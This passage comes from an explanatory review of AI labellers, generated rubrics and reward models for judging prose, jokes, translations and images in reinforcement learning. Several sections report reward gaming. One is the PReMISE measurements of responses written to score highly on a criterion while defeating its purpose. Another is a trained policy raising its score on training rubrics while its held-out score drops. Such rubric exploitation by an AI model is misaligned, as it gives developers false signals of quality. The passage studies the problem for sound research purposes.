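| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The first round of training on papers raised the policy's score on the rubrics it trained on from 8.1 to 11.0, above the experts' score, but its score on the second set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The second round repaired that loss. For stories, Li and colleagues report scores only on the rubrics used in training, so the rise from 2.8 to 8.2 could have come with a similar loss.

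Kimi had written the instructions for the second set of paper rubrics to separate the experts from the Qwen policy. On these rubrics, other models again scored above the experts, with GPT-5.6 at 11.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 11.2. This fits the suspicion that the method finds the current policy's faults, and it is a good reason for the repeated revisions.

Some qualities didn't affect the rubric score at all. In the stories, sentences averaged 17 words for the human authors, 13 for the untrained model, and 27 for the model after training on the rubrics. Li and colleagues then added a second reward, computed by a short program, for staying close to the human text on twelve countable features such as sentence length and punctuation. This reduced the average to about 20 words, a change in style most readers would notice, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

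The scores also depend heavily on which labeller applies the criteria. With the same story rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored the novelists 4.5 points above Muse Spark 1.1, while Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.8 points below it. Li and colleagues suggest that the Qwen labeller used in training was too weak for the Wikipedia task, which would explain the small gain there. The reply to Polanyi is therefore at least partly right, because a labeller does bring its own understanding to the words of a rubric. But some labellers don't understand those words well enough, and better wording won't necessarily make up for that.

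The human tests were small. In a blind comparison of sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 16 times to 2. For stories, they preferred it 19 times to 1, partly because the untrained model kept using similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that this claim rested on only these 38 judgments.

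These tests are decent evidence that the training improved a mid-sized model. They don't show how the trained model's writing compares with the experts' or a stronger model's, because nobody made those comparisons. The judgments of a few researchers also can't represent those of readers in general. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that people disagree about whether a given text is slop, although ratings of qualities such as coherence and relevance help explain their judgments.

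### Criteria written by models

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt takes people a long time, so developers usually have a model do it. But a poor rubric can be worse than none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with a large set of human votes between chatbot answers. It agreed with 67.1% of the votes without a rubric, but with only 55.2%, not much better than chance, when it first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone.

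Their remedy raised agreement to 73.7%. A model reads eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most responses pass does little to tell them apart. The procedure then removes criteria that overlap and any that favour a weak model's response over a stronger model's. In tests on a separate benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

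Twenty criteria can still amount to very few if they tend to be wrong together. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong response. The limit falls as this ratio rises:

(w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how well each criterion identifies the better response, and Σ measures how much the criteria's errors vary and how far they vary together. If m criteria are equally useful and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the ratio is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times its value for one criterion. With 20 criteria and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 1.9. Twenty criteria that all reward detail in slightly different ways might therefore be less useful than two independent ones. Shen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to criteria that usually agree.

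Their filter treats the stronger model's response as the better one. That is a reasonable guess for factual questions, but it could do harm for prose. The filter would tend to keep criteria that favour the stronger model's habits, and the Meta experiment suggests those habits are part of the problem.

People still write better criteria than models do, at least where the requirements are fairly objective. *RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. AI labellers using human-written rubrics picked the better response about 27 percentage points more often than those using their own, and extra computing didn't close the gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to requirements that the prompt implies but doesn't state. The benchmark shows that people are better at spelling out these requirements, but it provides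 little evidence about whether they can spell out taste, because a senior reviewer had removed subjective and ambiguous items from the human rubrics.

Generated rubrics also depend on which model writes them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics from the same model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models.

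### Checking a rubric before training on it

A generated rubric can resemble an expert's and still be a poor target for training. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, using 105 health questions with expert-written criteria. They had GPT-5.6-Terra answer each question, then edit its answer only as much as needed to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. Then they counted how many of the experts' criteria the edited answer met that the original had not.

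Editing answers to satisfy rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve their scores on the experts' criteria, and editing them to satisfy rubrics from Claude Opus 5 improved those scores only slightly. Both sets of rubrics had looked moderately good on the usual checks, since their wording overlapped with the experts' and their scores correlated with the experts' scores. When Skalnes and colleagues instead edited answers to fail the generated criteria, scores on the experts' criteria fell substantially. Generated rubrics seem to be better for catching bad answers than for improving decent ones. Song and colleagues suggested something similar about labellers and prose, but here the experts' criteria provide an outside standard.

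Amazon researchers took people's choices as the starting point. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, had a model list 5 to 15 differences between the two responses in each preference pair, then merged thousands of these into a general rubric of about 20 criteria. A difference that often separates responses may not predict which one people prefer. Length is an example, since the longer response may win only about half the time. Dropping criteria of this sort raised labellers' agreement with the recorded preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. (Roy and colleagues describe their data as human preferences, but GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback.)

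They also measured how easily a response could score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. One model wrote responses to exploit each criterion, a labeller scored them, and another model checked whether the high-scoring responses were genuine exploits. Under the original rubric, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. A model then rewrote the criteria, for example by capping the score or naming things not to reward, and the success rate fell to 36.0%. These rates are approximate, since human annotators agreed with only about 73% of the exploits the checking model identified.

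Rewriting the rubric made it harder to exploit but no better at predicting preferences. The rubric selected to predict preferences was only slightly harder to exploit, at 43.2%. None of the five other methods that Roy and colleagues compared did best on every measure either. A developer who checks only the agreement rate could therefore choose a rubric that a policy will quickly learn to exploit.

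The comparison also suggests that a rubric's contents can have surprisingly little effect on agreement. One method produced about 3 criteria on average and another about 26, but labellers using them matched 67.5% and 68.2% of the preferences, respectively. The labellers were probably relying mostly on their own sense of a good answer, whichever criteria they were given.

### Whether a labeller's reasons explain its scores

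If labellers rely on their own sense of quality, it would help to know what that sense consists of. Many models write out their reasoning before they give a score, so a developer could look there. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) tested whether the stated reasons match what affects the score.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, rated 30 texts that ranged from Toni Morrison to anonymous forum posts. Its reasoning about the best texts often included praise for "precise vocabulary" and "word choice". Moëll then took five famous prose passages and damaged one feature at a time. In the vocabulary version of the opening of *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful" became "124 was mean", and the baby's "venom" became "anger". The model scored all the versions out of 10, and Moëll ran the experiment five times.

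Simpler words lowered the score by an average of 0.41 points, the least of any change. Removing the imagery lowered it by 0.56, flattening the rhythm by 1.99, and making the voice generic by 2.34. Breaking up the sentence structure lowered it the most, by 2.78. In a single run with another model, QwQ, simpler words lowered the score by 0.40, and the changes to structure and voice again lowered it much more. So a developer who built a rubric from the model's stated reasons would give word choice far more weight than it had in the model's actual scoring.

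The comparison isn't entirely fair, because swapping a few words changes a passage less than rebuilding its sentences does. The model had also named the author or the book for four of the five literary openings among the 30 texts, and may have given *Beloved* credit because it recognized the book. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether readers would have reacted differently.

The importance of each feature also varied widely between authors. Rewriting the passage in a neutral voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4. No fixed weight for "voice" could reproduce both drops. A labeller that grades the whole passage can give voice more weight for Woolf than for Orwell, but its written reasons may not show this.

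## Judging prose and humour

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models would praise prose that makes no sense. Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and he sees a surveillance camera. Heilig then made the text increasingly strange by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, including one that contained the words "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

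The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports that the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models judged the argument, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

Heilig published a first experiment of this kind in August 2025, and the later tests covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest model in March 2026. In between, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and Heilig suspects that OpenAI had adjusted it to recognise them. If so, the model learned to recognise particular phrases but still favoured that kind of writing.

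Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, agreed that such text can short-circuit a model's judgment, but said it's "not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings". Readers have blind spots too. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites research in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. *Technologies of Literature* discusses a 2024 study in which non-expert readers generally preferred AI poems in the style of canonical poets to poems by people.

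Neither result shows quite the same failing. A famous name is some evidence about a text, even if readers rely on it too much, and preferring an accessible imitation is different from admiring gibberish. A proper test of Shevlin's point would give Heilig's texts to readers. Even if readers judged them just as badly, their mistakes would probably vary more than a single labeller's.

### Stories that readers voted for

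Nonsense is an extreme case, because labellers mostly compare texts that make sense during training. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested labellers on ordinary stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like.

Raw vote counts make poor labels because a story that appears early has more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later and the vote counts differed by at least 25%. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes. The longer story still had more votes in about 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until this was true of only half. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

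In one pair, the prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist. The winning story describes a singer who bows to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing story, Satan defeats God, and the last line reveals that the fight took place in an asylum.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the prompted labellers (models given only instructions, with no further training for the task). It chose the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 reached 70%, and small open models did little better than chance. Each family of models was tested with the best of six versions of the instructions, some of which asked outright which story would get more votes on Reddit. Two kinds of reward model trained on the older pairs reached 78%, although they were built on much smaller language models than Claude.

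The labellers scored 73% on pairs balanced for length, which is hard to explain if they rely only on surface features. Their judgments evidently match some of the forum's taste, and training on votes added only five points.

Careful selection of the votes mattered more than their number. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on about 395,000 pairs without correcting for timing or length, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs corrected for timing but not length, it reached 70% and mostly chose the longer story. Training on the 43,827 selected pairs gave better results than either.

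Writing out reasons before choosing lowered a trained model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. The model was trained on reasons written by GPT-4.1, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's idea of a good story along with its way of explaining one. Prompted labellers were right noticeably more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on AI writing, which it would have to judge in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. When 46 people compared these, they preferred the one the model had rated best only 56.4% of the time. This is weak agreement for stories the model had placed at opposite ends of a large batch, and it suggests that much of what the model had learned from people's stories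 did not apply to AI stories.

### What expert editors change

Votes show which story people liked, but an edit also shows where a text went wrong. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had improved. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,000 of them to prefer the edited version and to predict the scores.

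They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The reward model chose the better text 74% of the time, averaged over the five sources. The prompted labellers ranged from 41% for GPT-4o to 64% for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Five worked examples in the instructions raised GPT-4o to 54%, and adding more did not help.

The separate results are more informative than the average. The last column below comes from Fein and colleagues, who ran their own reward model on the same sources.

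| Texts compared | Prompted o3 | AI-text detector | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's text and an AI's | 68% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Long stories, some by AI | 85% | 73% | 81% | 47% |
| AI paragraphs and expert edits | 41% | 57% | 73% | 48% |
| An award-winning author and a student's imitation | 68% | 47% | 67% | 67% |
| Two chatbots' answers, judged by a crowd | 60% | 48% | 51% | 54% |

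A model can get the perfect score in the first row without taste, since a commercial program that only detects AI text gets it too. Without that row, the model trained on edits averages 68% and o3 averages 63%, so the trained model's lead falls from ten points to about four.

Its clearest advantage is on the expert edits. Every prompted labeller scored between 38% and 41% there, so they usually chose the version experts considered worse. GPT-4o also chose the AI's text over the person's in more than nine pairs out of ten. But when both texts came from people, o3 did as well as either trained model. The prompted labellers made their worst mistakes on AI prose, which is what they would judge in training.

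In one example of such a mistake from the same paper, a model compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version of the scene. Ernaux describes a dinner in a smart restaurant and the resentment of guests who felt despised there. The model's version explains that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model chose its own version and praised that version's emotional depth. This choice may reflect self-preference or a more general preference for prose that states its meaning outright.

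Newer models have not obviously outgrown the problem, judging by the preference for AI text in Meta's study of paper sections.

Training a model on expert edits also does not teach it to judge quality in general. On the chatbot answers judged by a crowd, the model trained this way scored barely above chance, and o3 did better. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's votes are noisy, which is plausible, but experts and ordinary users may also want different things from a chatbot.

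The reward model was much more reliable about large differences than small ones. In a test with nine professional writers, an individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by half a point or less. When the scores differed by more than three points, agreement rose to 80%.

### How far experts agree about bad writing

A labeller can learn from experts what is wrong with a text only if the experts agree on it. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* tested whether three professional copy-editors agreed. They read the same 45 news articles and ten short answers to questions, said whether each was slop, and marked the passages with problems such as irrelevance, repetition or an unsuitable tone.

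In the news articles, 65% to 80% of what one editor marked overlapped with another's marks. But the editors hardly agreed on whether an article as a whole was slop. Cohen's kappa for pairs of editors ranged from −0.15, which is worse than chance, to 0.29. Kappa can look low when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of the articles slop. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.12 to 0.42, which is still weak.

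This may help explain how 1,000 edited paragraphs could teach a reward model so much. An edit records where an expert saw a problem, which is the part of the judgment experts seem to share, and it doesn't require a verdict on the whole text.

GPT-5 received the same guide as the editors, but its verdicts on whole texts agreed with theirs about as often as chance would predict (kappa of 0.01). The editors barely agreed with each other either, so this alone is weak evidence against GPT-5. Its marking of specific passages is stronger evidence, because the editors had marked only 14% of the text that GPT-5 marked, and GPT-5 missed nearly 90% of the text they had marked. Giving it up to five worked examples made almost no difference. A much smaller model trained on experts' marks did better, with about a third of its marked text matching the editors', but it also missed most of the problems.

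The labellers also noticed different problems. The explanations from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, were mostly about text with too little substance for its length. They mentioned tone and coherence less often than the editors did. Both qualities are hard to judge from a few words in isolation.

### Whether a pun survives translation

Some aspects of humour are less a matter of taste. A pun, for example, needs a word or phrase with two meanings. To translate the English joke "A skier retired because he was going downhill" into French, a professional translator gave the skier trouble with *remonter la pente*, which means both climbing back up the slope and recovering from hardship. A literal translation can keep the skier and the slope but lose the second meaning.

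*Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) compared AI labellers with native French speakers trained in translation. The French speakers found wordplay in 37% of a set of literal machine translations, while Gemini 3 Flash found it in 86% and GPT-5.1 in 74%. Both models also recognised most of the puns in professional translations, so their main error was finding wordplay where there was none. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the models may label a pun as preserved because the English original contains one.

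When the researchers asked only whether a translation was good, the labellers were too strict with the professional translations. GPT-5.1 approved 35% of them and Gemini 42%, though all of them preserved both the meaning and the wordplay. The two models approved a smaller share of the literal translations, 22% and 27% respectively, so their verdicts contained some information about quality.

A more structured method, GEMBA-MQM, did not solve this. The labeller lists a translation's errors and deducts points for each, but none of the error categories covers lost wordplay. Using this method, GPT-5.1 scored the professional translations 57 out of 100 and an AI system's translations 75, although people judged only 77% of the AI system's translations successful.

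A far simpler check, built from human translations, ranked translation systems better. Ermakova and colleagues listed the punning words in the human reference translations, then counted how often each system's translations contained one of them. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.95 with people's rankings. But the check would make a poor training reward, because a policy would often get no reward for inventing a good new pun. The best system in the 2025 data used a listed word in only 15% of its translations, while people judged 79% of a sample of its translations successful.

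### Which caption is funnier

Being able to recognise a joke doesn't mean being able to predict whether people will find it funny. Every week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers submit thousands of captions, and other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Humor in AI* that each contest collects about 780,000 ratings on average. Even the top ten captions average below "somewhat funny", so most raters often don't find the winning caption very funny.

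In the standard test, the labeller sees one caption from the top ten and another ranked around 1,000th, and has to pick the more popular one. GPT-4 Turbo did this correctly 67% of the time in 2024. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, found no clear progress in the models that followed. OpenAI's o3 also scored 67%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. GPT-4o was the best prompted labeller, with 71%. The comparison ends in the first half of 2025, so it doesn't cover current models.

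These scores are better than they look, because individual crowd workers chose the more popular caption only about 61% of the time. Five well-known experts from the caption-contest world, including cartoonists and editors, averaged 78%, and their majority vote reached 84%. Bob Mankoff, the contest's creator and a former cartoon editor of the magazine, had the highest individual score among them, at 85%.

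Zhou and colleagues first tried to close this gap by instructing the labellers to answer as various kinds of people. GPT-4o scored 73.5% both with no persona and as Bob Mankoff, and 71.3% as a *New Yorker* reader. It scored highest, at 76.5%, as a female lawyer, but probably by chance, since most of these figures rest on 200 pairs. The personas barely changed the verdicts. For example, the computer-science student persona agreed with the others 88% of the time.

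Training on people's choices worked much better. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, its accuracy on new cartoons rose to 84.7%. This matches the experts' majority vote, though the experts judged only 50 such pairs, so their accuracy is uncertain by about five points.

Some of that gain came from better information about the cartoons and the jokes. The labellers worked from written descriptions, and nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's contained mistakes. With the uncorrected descriptions, the fine-tuned model scored 81.3%. It also received explanations of each joke from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and without them it scored 79.4%.

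Explanations helped here, although written reasons had hurt the judgment of Reddit stories. One likely reason is that these explanations spelled out a cultural reference or a play on words that the labeller might otherwise miss, while the labeller still learned from people how much that mattered. Their quality also mattered, since GPT-4o's own explanations lowered its accuracy from 73% to 71%. A humour expert judged that o1-preview had explained more than 85% of the jokes well. Yet its explanations raised the untrained GPT-4o's accuracy only to 76%, so understanding why a caption is funny was not enough for the model to predict how many readers would laugh.

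When the captions were closer in popularity, with one ranked 30th to 39th and the other 300th to 309th, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 63%, while the experts averaged 62%. Two captions from the same policy may well be at least this close, so even an expert-level labeller would give a noisy signal during training.

### Whose sense of humour

The *New Yorker* result shows that a labeller can learn one audience's taste. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested whether taste learned from one audience carries over to another. They used jokes voted on by Reddit users, jokes judged by paid annotators, and 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, a website where visitors choose between AI-generated jokes.

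A language model first described how the two jokes in each pair differed, and the researchers reduced thousands of these descriptions to 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. For a new pair, the language model identifies which joke has more of each feature. A simple statistical model, fitted to people's choices, then determines how much each feature counts.

The trained model predicted the preferred joke 83% of the time for Reddit, 64% for the paid annotators and 77% for Humor Arena. When Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a labeller which joke was better, it scored 41%, 32% and 37%. These scores are suspiciously low, because guessing would give 50%. If the labeller chose a joke every time, reversing its choices for the paid annotators would have given 68%, better than the trained model. Either it tended to choose the jokes people liked less, or something in the procedure,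 such as counting unclear answers as mistakes, lowered its scores. The size of the improvement is therefore doubtful, but the trained model's results still suggest that an AI can often identify the relevant features of a joke without knowing how much an audience cares about them. Cao and colleagues found something similar when they reweighted labellers' assessments.

Weights fitted to one audience varied in how well they predicted the others. A model fitted to Reddit votes was almost useless for the other two audiences, at 51% and 52%. One fitted to Humor Arena was right 61% of the time for both of the others. The model fitted to the paid annotators did best, at 66% for Humor Arena and 72% for Reddit, both higher than its 64% on the annotators themselves. Reddit votes may be easier to predict, perhaps because they partly reflect things other than how funny a joke is, such as how many people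 saw it.

Tikhonov and Ivanov then used the Humor Arena preferences to choose among 50 candidate jokes for each prompt in an international competition. Human judges placed their system first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. The candidates came from strong models and an elaborate writing procedure, so the ranking can't show how much the selection contributed. Audiences seem to share some preferences, since a clear punchline and a subverted expectation helped predict the winner in all three datasets. Other features mattered only to particular audiences.

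## Judging images and other things that are seen or felt

Jokes and stories are made of words, which is mostly what language models learn from. A photograph or a meal affects people through their senses, and people never write down much of what they feel. Many recent models also accept images, so developers can show an AI labeller a picture and ask how beautiful it is. Some philosophers would deny that the answer is a judgment of beauty.

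### Whether a judge needs first-hand experience

The best-known form of this view is Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle (1980), which holds that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can hardly ever pass them on to another. By this principle, if a friend tells you that a film is beautiful, you may believe that your friend found it so, but you can't judge it beautiful until you have seen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the idea to Kant, who wrote that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, "a hundred voices all highly praising it" won't make him agree.

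If the principle is right, it is hard to explain why anyone reads film critics, as Nanay points out in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*. It is also unclear what counts as first-hand experience. A good photograph of a painting seems to be enough for some judgments. Tooming (2026), in *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance*, argues that imagination can be enough when the work calls for it, and discusses an "invisible sculpture" by Salvatore Garau. Some philosophers think that conceptual art refutes the principle, but *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that a qualified version survives.

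An AI labeller given an image has information about how the image looks, but nobody knows whether the labeller experiences anything. If it doesn't, its verdicts are not aesthetic judgments by Wollheim's principle, even if they often match people's.

One reply is that the labeller only needs to predict what people will prefer, which is a factual question about people rather than an aesthetic judgment. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn from reviews and sales records which perfumes people like. A correct prediction of someone's choice would train a reward model just as well as the choice itself.

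This reply works when annotators serve as evidence of a community's taste, but not when they have the authority to decide, because predicting their votes correctly doesn't give an AI the right to vote. It also depends on having enough evidence from people who had the experience. The perfume forecaster would struggle with a scent unlike any already on sale.

The philosopher Malcolm Budd defends relying on others in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that you can understand the claim that something is beautiful without having seen it, just as you can understand that an unseen object is green. But you may need to have seen something green before. A person can easily meet the equivalent condition for beauty, but an AI labeller may never have experienced anything as beautiful.

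*The Algorithmic Eye*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic. It argues that models like GPT-5 may come closer than any person to David Hume's ideal critic because they can compare more works and have fewer personal prejudices. But Hume also wanted critics to have "delicate sentiment", and the labellers that preferred AI prose to published writing were not free of prejudice.

### Where a person's tastes come from

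*Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026), an August essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, approaches the question from a critic's perspective. Celine Nguyen, who has worked as a product designer, spent much of adolescence looking at posters, fashion scans and websites, and peers and mentors later offered corrections. Nguyen admits that this sounds like pre-training followed by human feedback, and asks why a model couldn't do the same with more images and feedback.

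Nguyen argues that selectivity matters more than scale for the best creative work. Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books, by a count based on a copyright settlement, yet Nguyen still enjoys Lydia Davis's stories more than any by Claude Opus 4.8. But this argument is about writing, and an AI labeller might recognise a good story that it couldn't have written.

Another of Nguyen's examples is harder to answer. Nguyen always orders a cardamom pastry in cafés, a habit that began with a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish and baked them on Saturday mornings. A labeller could not learn this from the pastry or from most people's opinion of it.

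Nguyen also argues that good taste keeps changing, because people tire of a preference once everybody shares it. If so, a labeller that matches majority taste today will gradually become outdated, and training many models on its labels could make people tire sooner of the style it rates highest.

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, rejects the idea that taste is the last thing unique to humans. He points out that language models already contain judgments of taste, from literary criticism to ratings of their own responses. That is a good reason to expect a labeller to have learned the tastes people have recorded. It doesn't help with the pastry, but a labeller could ask about that.

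### Interviewing people about their tastes

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, rate 300 photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed each participant by text in Japanese, asking 35 questions about their tastes, such as which subjects they liked and whether a picture had ever given them goosebumps.

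The researchers combined two ways of predicting a participant's ratings. An image model with no language abilities learned average ratings from a large collection of photographs, then learned from the participant's own ratings. Separately, Claude studied the interview and the photographs with the largest prediction errors, and described qualities that might explain those errors. Another language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph. A statistical model then combined these scores with the image model's prediction.

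On 45 photographs kept aside for testing, the combined system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the image model alone. The 0.012-point gain was statistically significant, but it is about a fortieth of the smallest step on the scale.

The improvement was much larger for photographs that participants had rated 5, where the error fell by 21% on average. A developer would most want to identify these photographs, but they made up only 59 of the 1,350 test ratings. A system that simply predicted higher scores would also do better on them.

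The interview seems to have contributed very little. Without it, the combined system's error was 0.552, no longer significantly lower than the image model's. Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview was crucial, but their other results don't support this. They tested ten versions of the system with and without interview data, and the interview lowered the average error in only one and raised it in eight. Perhaps the participants couldn't put their tastes into words, as Polanyi would have expected, or perhaps the system made poor use of what they said.

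The combined system also had a lower average error than six prompted language models, the other participants, and the participants themselves when they rated the same photographs again more than two weeks later. The researchers had five other participants predict each person's ratings, and the table shows for how many of the 30 people each method beat the best of those five.

| Method | People for whom it beat the best human predictor |
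|---|---|
| Combined system | 22 |
| Image model alone | 22 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 14 |
| The person's own later ratings | 14 |
| Average rating by the other 29 participants | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 5 |

The comparison is unfair to the prompted models, which were given only 12 of a person's ratings for each prediction, while the image model had 255 for training and tuning. The human predictors could study all 255 ratings and a summary of the interview, yet they had the largest average error, and their mistakes were biased towards their own tastes.

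When a system predicts a person's ratings better than their own later ratings do, the result is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose someone's ratings of a photograph are normally distributed around a stable value. On average, two of these ratings will differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from the stable value. A system that had learned only the stable value would therefore predict the first rating better than the second rating does.

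The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a young adult's taste in photographs from a few hundred ratings. It's weak evidence that AI could replace those ratings, because the image model that contributed most to the predictions had learned from people. The experiment also had very few participants, nearly all of them men, so it can't show whether the small gain from adding language models would hold for older people or for paintings.

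### Beauty ratings without the bodily sensations

If experiencing beauty partly means feeling something in the body, a labeller without a body might misjudge it. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), by the same researchers, investigates this. Interoception is the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, such as a fluttering stomach.

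The researchers used data from 511 people, who each viewed 18 photographs from a set of 347. The participants rated each photograph's beauty from 1 to 9, chose three emotions from a list of 32, and clicked on a body outline to show where they felt something. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions, though newer models have since replaced these.

The models' average beauty ratings followed the human averages closely. The line of best fit was

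AI rating = 0.97 × human rating + 1.36

so the models were more generous by a nearly constant amount, which hardly affects comparisons. Their average was also closer to a typical person's rating than another person's rating was, though the human average was closer still.

People and models also mostly associated the same emotions with beauty. For both, joy and satisfaction rose with beauty, while disgust fell. But the models also linked beauty strongly to awe, and people didn't. Abe and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from writing about aesthetics, where beauty and awe often appear together.

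The results for bodily sensations were quite different. People reported relatively more feeling in the upper abdomen when they found a photograph beautiful. None of the models reproduced this, and instead they mostly gave lower ratings for feeling in the hands and feet. This may be because people rarely describe such sensations precisely, so text contains little to learn from. Training may also have contributed, since an earlier constitution for Claude included a principle against implying that it has a body. The methods also differed, with people clicking on a picture and the models giving numbers for seven body parts.

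The researchers see this mismatch as a problem for making AI more like people. It is more encouraging for AI feedback, because the models predicted average beauty ratings well even though they got the accompanying sensations wrong. This result supports the reply to Wollheim. But everyday photographs are an easy case. Sensation matters more in judging a meal or a perfume, and Meskin and Robson's *Taste and Acquaintance* (2015) questions the old analogy between tasting food and judging art. Success with photographs may therefore be weak evidence of success with food.

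### Training on AI scores for web pages

A web page has to look good as well as work, and its code alone doesn't show how it looks. In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities trained small models to design pages, using AI scores as the reward. One program checked that the code was valid. GPT-5 then scored a screenshot for how well it followed the instructions, its visual elements and its layout. GPT-4o tried the buttons and other controls, and the page got a point for each one that responded correctly.

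Before this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 358,000 examples of charts and web pages written by stronger models. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Stage | Appearance score | Controls that worked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.3 | 0.67 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 78.1 | 0.62 |
| After training on AI scores | 81.9 | 1.04 |

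More than half of the improvement in appearance came from copying stronger models, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found for chat. Training on AI scores produced the rest, as well as all of the improvement in the controls, though whether a button works is much closer to a checkable fact than to a matter of taste.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a reward from a labeller that read the code without seeing or using the page. With this reward, the appearance score reached only 79.0, and the average number of working controls was 0.71. These results seem to support first-hand experience, or at least showing the labeller what people will see, but the final test used the same kind of AI scoring as the training, which favoured the models trained with that kind of scoring.

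Ten people also compared 200 pairs of pages, and GPT-5 agreed with them more often (80.9% of the time) than they agreed with each other (68.7%). People preferred the trained models' pages to those of two larger open models, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI scores from that of the examples.

The scoring instructions favour "modern design features such as lighting, transparency, and gradients". Nguyen learned to recognise the Swiss style of design by its typeface, black-and-white palette and strong grid. A page in that style could lose points because its designer deliberately left out those effects.

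### When the prompt asks for something ugly

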